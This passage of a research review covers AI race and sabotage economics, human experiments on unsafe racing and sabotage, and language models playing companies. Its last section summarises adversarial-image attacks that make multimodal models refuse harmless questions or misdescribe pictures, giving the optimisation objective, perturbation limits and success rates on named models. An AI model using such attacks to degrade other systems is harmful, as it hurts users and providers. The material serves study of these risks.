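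These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that knowledge increases danger, because the two involve different kinds of knowledge. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, while in the 2026 models, companies can see what a rival has done and respond. A public ranking shows how strong rivals are, and an outside check on safeguards shows what they have done, so the two could have opposite effects on safety.

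#### How much faster is a race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. In the main case, the transition takes 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if a common rule binds all three.

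Delay is useful in this model because safety researchers keep learning while capability advances more slowly. Gan calculates how much one more month would reduce the hazard added up over the whole period, and how large that reduction has to be before a laboratory accepts the delay. This second number is the hurdle. For a racing laboratory it is

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent, which measures how much they prefer profit now to profit later. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of the industry's total value. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning that prize.

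With three laboratories, π is 0.5 and κ is 0.075. The first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 percent, because no laboratory can get ahead of the others and together they take the whole hazard into account.

| | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
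|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would use half their computing power for capability research, and then chose the value of κ that made this an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for laboratories to race that fast, and how much slower they would go under a common rule on the same assumptions. It can't show whether competition really makes them race that fast.

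The results are sensitive to that choice. With κ at half its fitted value, three laboratories take 29.4 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. The results also depend on the chance of catastrophe assumed at the start. If Gan starts from 25 percent and refits the model, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. If the starting chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

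Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three laboratories slows to the speed the rule would set, the other two reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single company that credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, how rivals respond depends on the size of the prize, and near the starting point they barely respond. Gan also argues that the voluntary safety accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

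The laboratories also offset part of any improvement in safety by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their original speed.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

In these disaster models, a provider has a selfish reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would end its own profits. Each of the three laboratories in Gan's model takes into account a third of the hazard it creates. But a faked sexual image mainly harms the woman in it, and the provider may ignore that harm unless a court, a regulator or its customers force it to act otherwise.

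Greater danger therefore has different effects in the two models. A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but raising the harm to outsiders from 6 to 60 in the filter game does not change either company's choice. A provider can also leave a market without being harmed by what its former rivals do there. For example, OpenAI does not lose money when another company's video generator produces deepfakes, so it cannot justify staying in video by saying the damage would reach it anyway.

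Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the speed of the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. But for media generators, publication can increase the danger, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters.

The temptation to take customers from a more careful rival does carry over, as do the weakness of acting alone and the threat of retaliation. The filter game shows how retaliation could work. Suppose the two companies face the same choice every three months, and each will drop its filter for good if the other does. A company that drops its filter first earns 3 a month more during the first quarter and 1 a month less in every quarter after that. It does better by keeping the filter if it values a dollar next quarter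 at 75 cents or more today. If the rival needs two quarters to notice, this threshold rises to about 87 cents.

An established company would normally pass either test, but one that may run out of money or leave the market within the year might not. Rivals can also detect cuts to safety more easily than in Gan's race. Anyone with an account can type a forbidden prompt into an image generator and see whether the filter still works, whereas an unreleased model is hard to inspect from outside.

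#### Launching early when others bear the harm

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model closer to the case of the faked image. An unsafe product harms society, and the company pays for only part of the harm through liability. Two companies each decide whether to launch now or test first and launch later. The first to launch gets a larger share of the market. A launch also reveals whether the technology is safe, and a company can withdraw it if it is not.

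A strong enough first-mover advantage makes both companies launch early, even when they would earn more in total by waiting. Sometimes each launches only because it expects the other to, in a race driven by fear of missing out. When tests are imprecise, the opposite can happen. Each company prefers to let the other take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe, and fewer launch early than would be best for their joint profits. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the companies go from launching too soon to launching too little. At a still higher risk, neither company launches early, and neither would if they cooperated.

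Making a company pay for all the harm would not give it the right incentives in this model, because it doesn't receive all the benefits. For a company with no competitors, private and social incentives match when

unpaid harm / liability = customers' benefit / profit

Suppose a safe product would bring the company 20 and its customers 60, while an unsafe one would cause 100 in harm. The customers' benefit is three times the company's profit, so the harm the company doesn't pay for should be three times the amount it does pay. Making the company pay 25 gives it the right incentive to wait or launch, but leaves victims with a loss of 75. Liability alone also doesn't remove the advantage of being first, so Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation.

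The model fits a product with an unknown defect better than it fits a media generator. A provider knows before launch that some people will try to make sexual deepfakes, and withdrawing the generator does not remove the pictures people have already made.

### Reasons to keep a safeguard

Customers can change the result of the filter game without a fine. Suppose advertising agencies and schools pay a provider an extra 4 if it has a filter. If the rival keeps its filter, a company then earns 14 by keeping its own and 13 by dropping it. If the rival has dropped its filter, the company earns 11 by keeping its own and 9 by dropping it. Any premium above 3 has the same effect on the companies' choices as a fine above 3.

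Customers mostly pay for safety that benefits them, though. An advertising agency may pay to keep its campaign out of a scandal, but a person who wants to make a deepfake will not pay for a filter that blocks it. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, notes that the way a provider sells AI can raise or lower users' demand for safety. A provider that sells to schools, for example, has different incentives from one that sells subscriptions to anonymous individuals.

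Buyers also need to understand the risks of AI products. A Civitas Institute article that argues for a competitive AI market lists this as the first condition for such a market to produce aligned AI, meaning AI that acts as people intend. The article reports progress, partly because laws such as California's SB 53 require some disclosure. A customer can judge the quality of a picture in seconds, but finding out how often a filter fails takes systematic testing.

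Lawsuits and damage to a provider's reputation work like the fine in the filter game, and like the fine, they are weak when few cases come to light. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are widely spread or delayed. A deepfake that circulates in a private school chat may never reach a journalist or a court. A scandal over a deepfake of a famous actor is much harder to ignore, so providers' concern for their reputation probably protects celebrities better than schoolchildren.

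#### Competing by being different

A provider may also keep its customers by offering something its rivals do not. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies people who sell what they make with generative tools, in markets where similar products reduce each other's value. For example, two illustrators might each choose between making posters in a popular style worth 10 and a rarer one worth 6. If both choose the popular style, they split its value and get 5 each, so either would do better by switching to the rarer one.

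In Raghavan's model, an illustrator can make a tool's output more random by changing the prompt, but cannot make it favour the rarer style. A different generator might favour that style, so illustrators have a reason to use different generators, and providers have a reason to build them.

Stronger competition makes the output more varied, but still less varied than would be best for everyone. The best tool for a person working alone may not be the best in a crowded market, and a weaker model can keep some of its users. Raghavan tested the theory by having language models play a word game in which an answer scores only if it is both correct and unique. In a further experiment, players used text-to-image models to compete at matching target images. The theory's main predictions held in both experiments.

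If a lower-ranked generator can survive by having its own style, its maker has less need to win customers by weakening safeguards. But a provider can also set itself apart by leaving out a filter. If it alone allows sexual images of real people, it has no competition for customers who want them. Raghavan's model doesn't include harm to people outside the market, so it can't be used to determine which kind of difference is more profitable.

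*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) adds platforms that choose which models to offer, much as Runway sells access to other companies' image models. Each user goes to the platform whose model suits them best. In one example, half the users rate model 1 at 0.90 and the other half rate it at 0.35. The same two groups rate model 2 at 0.85 and 0.80. Two platforms choose different models, so the first group gets 0.90 and the second gets 0.80, for an average quality of 0.85.

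A third model then enters the market and appeals to both groups. Both platforms switch to it, which leaves users with less choice between platforms and lowers average quality slightly, to 0.84. These scores measure what users like, not safety. But a minority that wanted a stricter filter could lose it in the same way if every platform switched to one popular model that lacked it.

### When harming a rival pays

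A company can also get ahead by harming a competitor. Economists call this sabotage when it happens in a contest. *Sabotage in contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines it as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. The idea comes partly from research on pay. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) shows that workers have an incentive not to cooperate when their pay depends on how they compare with colleagues, and that smaller pay differences weaken this incentive.

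The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose the most popular video generator earns $100 million a year and the runner-up earns $60 million. If interference raises the runner-up's chance of taking first place by 5 percentage points, it is worth 5 percent of the $40 million difference, or $2 million. If the leader earned only $10 million more, the same act would be worth $500,000. Interference that costs $1 million would therefore be profitable only in the first market. Interference is more attractive in markets that give most of the reward to the leader. It is also more attractive in close contests, where a small change in performance can change the order.

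In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler note that most sabotage targets the most able contestant. They also find that the possibility of sabotage lowers everyone's productive effort, since a company that works hard to take the lead becomes the main target. A provider that expects attacks on its model might still spend more on making it robust, which would benefit its users.

Interference can be profitable even when nobody is competing for first place. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to raise prices later. Predatory pricing costs a large company a lot of money now for an uncertain reward. Raising a rival's costs can bring a profit immediately, because the rival sells less and the market price rises. The rival doesn't have to leave the market, and the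 attacker doesn't need to be richer than its victim. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) adds that the attacker does not necessarily need market power in the usual sense.

Suppose a large provider raises its smaller rivals' costs by 40 cents per video clip. The rivals produce less, and the market price rises by 15 cents. If the scheme costs the large provider 5 cents a clip, it makes 10 cents more on each one, even if it sells no more clips than before. Salop and Scheffman's condition for the strategy to be profitable is that the price the company can get for its original output must rise by more than its own average cost. The strategy works badly when customers readily stop buying in response to higher prices, because the price then hardly rises.

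The 1983 paper describes several ways to do this, and some have close parallels in AI:

- A company can persuade suppliers not to deal with a rival. Salop and Scheffman discuss a department store that may have persuaded manufacturers to stop supplying a competing shop, Klor's. A cloud company could do something similar by refusing computing power to a startup.
- It can buy up scarce inputs, or bid up their price. The 1987 paper analyses this as "overbuying". Chips and specialised staff are the obvious inputs for a model provider.
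- It can use a supplier it owns to charge rivals more. The supplier loses some sales, but the company's main business gains more than that. This matters where a cloud company also sells its own models.
- It can support a compulsory product standard that costs it almost nothing but is expensive for others. A safety rule could have this effect if large companies already met it, although the rule might still protect the public.

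A large provider might support compulsory watermarks because they help viewers, because they burden startups, or both. Its costs and its rivals' costs would be the same in each case, which makes its motives harder to judge.

#### The odds of getting caught

Secretly interfering with a rival's model also carries the risk of exposure. Suppose an attack makes a rival's MLLM refuse harmless questions, and 100,000 users leave it. Each user is worth $50, so the rival loses $5 million. A quarter of those users switch to the attacker, which gains $1.25 million. The attack costs $200,000, and exposure would cost the attacker $30 million in fines, damages and lost customers.

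If the chance of exposure is 1 percent, the expected cost of getting caught is $300,000, and the attacker makes $750,000 on average. At 5 percent, the expected cost is $1.5 million, and the attacker loses $450,000 on average. The attack breaks even at 3.5 percent. Even a profitable attack costs the victim much more than it earns the attacker, and the users who leave also lose a service they had preferred.

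The result depends heavily on how many of the departing users the attacker wins. With more competitors to choose from, fewer of them come to the attacker:

| Share of departing users who join the attacker | Attacker's gain before costs | Highest chance of exposure at which the attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no other rivals) | $5 million | 16% |
| 25% | $1.25 million | 3.5% |
| 10% | $0.5 million | 1% |
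| 4% | $0.2 million | never |

When a company harms a rival in a crowded market, most of the benefit goes to other competitors that took no risk, so each company would prefer someone else to carry out the attack. A larger number of rivals therefore reduces the incentive to harm any one of them, whereas in most of the race models it increases the pressure to cut safety. The incentive to harm a rival also depends on where its users would go, because they may see one provider as the natural substitute for another. If almost everyone who left Kling chose ByteDance's Seedance, ByteDance would have much the same incentive to harm Kling in a market of ten companies as in a market of two.

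An attack that hits every rival at once also avoids the dilution. Shao and colleagues' altered images could do this if they made all competing models refuse while the attacker's own model kept working. Users who gave up on one model would find the same problem with the others, and most who kept looking would end up with the attacker.

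## Experiments with people in simulated races and contests

Formal models of races and sabotage predict what players would do if they cared only about their earnings. In laboratory experiments, researchers pay people to play similar games and record what they choose. Participants in the main experiments develop an unnamed technology, pick numbers or stuff envelopes. None of these experiments concerns multimodal models in particular.

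### An AI race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more points immediately:

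| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

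With a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27. At 90 percent, the unsafe pair can expect only 7 each, so the safe pair does better in both versions.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. They measured this attitude by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points.

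The data supported neither prediction. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. On average, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the results of the other two. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The raw difference is statistically significant, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the raw difference.

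### How players responded to their rivals

The best-known claims from this experiment come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the preregistered predictions had failed. In the main regressions, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.61 to 0.64 in the fullest models. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were therefore 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. If that player chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move, the share would rise to about 65 percent after an Unsafe one.

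The researchers had preregistered a different regression to test attitudes to risk, and it allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race. In that model the coefficient falls to 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which both players took risks anyway.

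The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). Without players' first-round choices in the model, the figure drops to 27 percent and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose it again. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so a player's position partly depends on how much risk that player likes to take.

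Exploratory results need replication because researchers who look at many patterns will find some by chance. If twenty independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The opponent effect in the main regressions is unlikely to be luck, with p about 0.001 to 0.002, but the effect of falling behind could easily disappear in a new sample. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, refitted the regression and got almost identical coefficients, but they used the same participants' data, so they confirmed only the calculation. A stronger test would use a computer opponent that chooses at random, so that its moves could not depend on the pair's history.

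Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been safer developing the technology alone. It does offer some evidence that, when people compete, one player's risk-taking encourages the other's.

### Sabotage for a prize

In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (working paper 2009, journal version 2011), Harbring and Irlenbusch put 336 students into groups of four. One player in each group set the prizes, and the other three competed for them over 30 rounds. In most groups, each competitor chose an amount of effort from 0 to 100, which raised their own output, and an amount of sabotage from 0 to 50, which lowered the output of both rivals. Effort and sabotage both cost money. Luck could raise or lower output by up to 60 units, and the competitor with the highest output won the larger prize. Because sabotage was a number players typed in, the researchers could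 measure it exactly, which is rarely possible in a workplace.

Sabotage increased with the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes, as Lazear's theory predicts. Widening the gap by 100 units of the experiment's currency added about 4 units of sabotage, half the increase the theory predicts for players who care only about money. With neutrally worded instructions, competitors chose an average of 11.0 units of sabotage when the prizes were unequal and 5.7 when everyone received the same pay, even though sabotage could then only cost them money.

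Some groups read neutral instructions that called the two choices A and B. Others read about an employer and employees, in instructions that used the word "sabotage". Average sabotage was 9.5 in the neutral groups and 7.1 in the others. The evidence for this difference is moderate, since a direct comparison of the groups is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Letting all four players exchange messages had a larger effect, cutting average sabotage to 4.4. Many groups agreed on high, equal pay in return for hard work, which removed the reason to sabotage each other. The improvement disappeared in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. In a market, no single player can set equal prizes for everyone.

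The number of contestants made virtually no difference in an earlier experiment, *How many winners are good to have?* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2008). Contestants in experiments of this type usually sabotage all their rivals at once, so this result does not contradict the argument that crowded markets discourage interference.

#### Unfair ratings

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm studied a less direct kind of sabotage. They had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend 30 minutes printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. The students then counted one another's envelopes and rated their quality. A postal worker later did the same independently, and the researchers measured sabotage as the gap between the two assessments.

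Some students earned a dollar for each envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the best output. In one version of this contest, the other students' assessments helped decide who won.

| Payment | Envelopes made | Quality-adjusted, postal worker's assessment | Quality-adjusted, other students' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, only the supervisor's assessment counts | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
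| Bonus, students' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus alone raised output, but output fell below its original level once rivals could influence the result. Students in that version undervalued one another's work by two envelopes on average. They usually understated a rival's output slightly, and only nine reports credited a rival with no envelopes. They undercounted more when the rival had produced more than they had.

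Carpenter and colleagues attribute the lower output to students who expected unfair treatment and so worked less. When their statistical model includes these expectations, the drop in output disappears. However, the students reported their expectations after they had done the work and assessed one another, so some may have been explaining a poor performance in hindsight.

Something similar to the rating experiment could happen in public rankings of media generators. A provider could arrange for people to vote against a rival's clips, which would misreport the rival's quality without tampering with its model. If providers came to expect this, they might invest less in quality, although those with paying customers have other reasons to make a good product.

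### Language models in the companies' place

Researchers have also begun using language models to play the companies, since software is cheaper than participants and can play thousands of rounds. Pham and colleagues gave seven models the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People varied much more from one another than copies of the same model did.

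Telling a model in its prompt that its company's executive was risk-seeking instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A researcher could therefore make the simulated companies reckless or careful by changing one sentence of the prompt.

A model can also make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues found that the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but their moves alone would not prove that they are tracking the game.

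The results of simulated markets depend just as heavily on which model runs the companies. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five companies competed on price for 365 simulated days. With Gemini 3 Flash running them, 87 percent went bankrupt after undercutting one another, while none did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), two companies run by language models instead drifted towards prices above the competitive level. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that such studies often use markets of only two companies with fixed rules.

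These simulations are useful for finding mistakes in a game's design before people play it. They would also be directly relevant if providers let language models set prices or decide when to release products. They are poor evidence about companies run by people, because the choice of model and prompt can determine the result.

### From the laboratory to companies

The prize in the simulated AI race was £2, and players had two minutes for each decision. A provider deciding whether to keep a filter may have millions of dollars at stake and weeks to consult lawyers and safety staff. Larger stakes do not necessarily remove the temptation to harm rivals. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study of football by Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, in which teams with more to gain from winning put more effort into scoring and dirty play. Those teams were organised and played under a referee, although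 a foul is much easier to see than a weakened filter.

Role-playing games can include some of the institutions that laboratory games leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies. The lead facilitators recall that companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Stealing model weights or technical secrets was among the most common moves. But these findings rest on the organisers' memories, and there was no comparison group. The game is about AI powerful enough to transform society, and it is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players may have raced because they came expecting to learn about a race.

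A more basic difference is that a setback in the AI race costs the winner money and hurts nobody else, whereas the harm from a deepfake falls on strangers. If setbacks in the race fell on strangers instead, two companies that always chose Unsafe would earn 68 points each, compared with 59 for two that always chose Safe. Researchers could test this by adding a third participant who loses money whenever a company has a setback.

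The game also has no customers who value safety. Choosing Unsafe earns a company 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever its rival does. If customers paid safe companies a premium of more than 1.4 points per round, Unsafe would lose its immediate advantage. The faster company would still win the 100-point prize for finishing first, but providers of video generators are not racing to a fixed endpoint.

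The labels may have made participants more careful than a company would be. The risky option was called Unsafe, and Harbring and Irlenbusch's results suggest that people do less harm when the harmful option is plainly named. By contrast, a provider that loosens a filter can describe the change as reducing unnecessary refusals.

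## Technical tests of whether one provider can degrade another's model

Computer scientists have tested several ways a provider could damage a rival's multimodal model or its reputation. In the most direct test, Shao and colleagues altered pictures to make MLLMs refuse harmless questions. This worked very well on models whose weights the attacker had. In later tests on closed models, which customers can reach only through the provider's own service, altered pictures often made the models describe something that wasn't there.

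### How a picture can trigger a refusal

The attacking provider posts its altered pictures online and waits for people to upload them to a competing MLLM. It does not tamper with the competitor's computers or training process, or with users' questions.

The attacker wants to alter a picture so that it makes the rival's model refuse (effectiveness), has no effect on the attacker's own model (locality), and looks unchanged to people (stealth).

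The attacker doesn't know what users will ask, so it has a language model write sample questions. Software then searches for a change to the picture that makes a refusal likely for all of them:

maximise (1/*N*) × Σ *p*(*R* | *m*, *x* + δ, *q*), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original picture, δ is the change to it and *R* is the wording of a refusal. The expression *p*(…) is the probability that the targeted model *m* gives this refusal when it receives the altered picture and question *q*. The sum covers all *N* combinations of model and question. For one model and two questions with refusal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.8.

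The condition on the right makes the changes hard to notice. Each pixel has colour values between 0 and 255, and no value may change by more than ε. Shao and colleagues set ε to 8, about 3 percent of the range.

In practice, the software minimises the sum of −log *p*, which is easier to calculate with and spreads the effect more evenly across questions. Suppose one alteration gives refusal probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for two questions, and another gives 0.5 for both. Both alterations average 0.5, but the sum of −log *p* (using natural logarithms) is 3.9 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so the software selects the second, which works moderately well on both questions.

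Locality needs no separate term. The researchers expected a picture computed for one model not to affect others, because each model has its own projector between the vision encoder and the language model.

### Refusal rates on open models

Shao and colleagues attacked four open-weight models, using 100 image-question pairs from each of four datasets, which cover everyday scenes, pictures containing text, and celebrity faces. They asked each question three times and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were refusals.

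The table gives the average refusal rate across the datasets. In the first column of results, the attacker knew the exact question. In the second, it knew roughly what users would ask, and in the third it had only general questions that might fit any picture.

| Targeted model | Exact question known | Similar questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
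| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

An attacker who did not know what users would ask could still cause refusals 88 percent of the time. In one dataset of everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the questions about unaltered pictures and answered 92 percent correctly. With altered pictures, its accuracy fell to about 3 percent.

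The attack caused refusals most easily with pictures of celebrities. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training had already made the models cautious about faces. If so, the attack exploits a safeguard, and training a model to be cautious may make it easier to sabotage. The experiment didn't compare more and less cautious versions of the same model, so this remains a guess.

An altered picture can also disrupt the rest of a conversation because it stays in the model's context. The models refused an average of 86 percent of questions unrelated to the picture. The effect weakens in longer conversations. In tests where the attacker had used general questions, LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate fell from 88 to about 70 percent when the researchers repeated a question over several rounds.

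Pictures computed for one model had almost no effect on the other three. When pictures were computed to target three models at once, those models refused 90, 80 and 80 percent of the time, while the untargeted fourth never refused. This second test used only ten pairs of images and questions.

### From open models to closed ones

The attack requires the target's weights, because the software has to calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a refusal. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. The four models in the experiment date from 2023, and their language models have only 7 billion parameters each.

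The locality result also counts against the attack. If a picture affects only the models it was computed for, it will spare the attacker's own model but will probably not affect a closed rival either. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also reports weak transfer between models for alterations aimed at one model's output probabilities. *PDA* (2026) took misleading pictures computed on LLaVA and tested them on three closed models, which still answered 76 to 82 percent of questions about everyday scenes correctly.

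Making a closed model misread a picture has proved much easier. An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog, for example, until several open vision encoders give it nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a bridge. The closed model's encoder has often learned similar associations, so the model may describe the altered photograph as a bridge. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90 percent for such an attack on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

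Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved this method and tried it on current models. In their main test, on 100 pictures, it succeeded 60 percent of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 16, twice Shao and colleagues' limit. In a separate comparison, they varied the limit:

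| Model | Changes up to 4 | Up to 8 | Up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

These rates are rough, since GPT-6 Luna's was 58 percent in this comparison and 76 percent in another with the same limit. A larger test on 1,000 pictures gave 53 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 97 percent for Grok 4.7, so the large difference between those two models is real.

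Newer models are not always harder to fool. The older version of the attack worked on 93 to 98 percent of pictures with GPT-5 but 40 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) similarly found small GPT-5 models more resistant than small GPT-4.1 models. But the same older attack worked on 85 percent of pictures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026). The two tests differed in other ways, so the gap between the Claude models may be smaller than these figures suggest.

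In these studies, an attack succeeds if the model's description resembles the target picture closely enough to pass a fairly low threshold. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own attack succeeded on 93 percent of pictures with GPT-5, but only 19 percent of the descriptions matched all three of the target's keywords. This distinction hardly matters for sabotage, because a rival also looks bad if its model mistakes the dog for something only vaguely like a bridge.

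#### Sparing the attacker's own model

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made the pictures for that test without querying the commercial models. Their attack still succeeded on 81 percent of pictures with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One altered picture could mislead several companies' models in the same way. This would help an attacker that wanted to harm all its rivals, but its own MLLM would probably make the same mistake.

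A provider might get around the problem by keeping a list of the pictures it had altered and having its own service recognise them. But this would make the scheme easier to expose. Investigators could show the pictures to every leading model and see which one was unaffected, and the list itself would be evidence.

A provider could probably make rivals' closed models misdescribe particular pictures today. No study described here has shown that it could make a rival's closed model refuse while its own model answered normally. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested whether their pictures caused refusals.

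#### Whether people would notice, and how many would be affected

People can sometimes see the larger alterations. Zhao and colleagues showed participants a mixture of altered and clean pictures and asked them to label each one. At a limit of 16, participants identified 42 percent of the altered pictures and mislabeled 2 percent of the clean ones. At a limit of 8, they identified 27 percent and mislabeled 7 percent. They knew that some pictures had been altered, so they were more suspicious than someone scrolling through social media would be.

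The attack also works only if people upload the altered pictures. A rival has no chance to alter a photograph of a departure board that a traveller uploads straight from a phone. If the attacker had altered one in 10,000 of the pictures uploaded to a model, and 88 percent of those caused a refusal, the model's overall refusal rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points, which users would not notice.

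Reaching more people could be expensive. Shao and colleagues needed about 46 minutes of graphics processor time per picture when they used general questions. At an assumed $2 an hour, a million pictures would cost about $1.5 million. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) presents a cheaper method, a single alteration that also works on pictures it was not computed for. This attack, too, causes wrong descriptions.

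A provider that owned a social network could alter far more pictures than one that had to post them itself. Shao and colleagues use Meta as a hypothetical example, since its users generally trust it. But websites often shrink and compress pictures, which can weaken an alteration. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, simulated this processing on product photographs altered to make an AI shopping agent choose the wrong item. It reduced the attack's success rate from 62 to 52 percent.

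Finding an altered picture would not prove that a rival had made it. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) reports the same refusal rates on LLaVA-1.5 as Shao and colleagues, but presents the method as a way for people to protect their privacy by altering their own pictures so that MLLMs will refuse to analyse them. An investigator would need to know who posted a picture and whether many similar ones could be traced to the same company.

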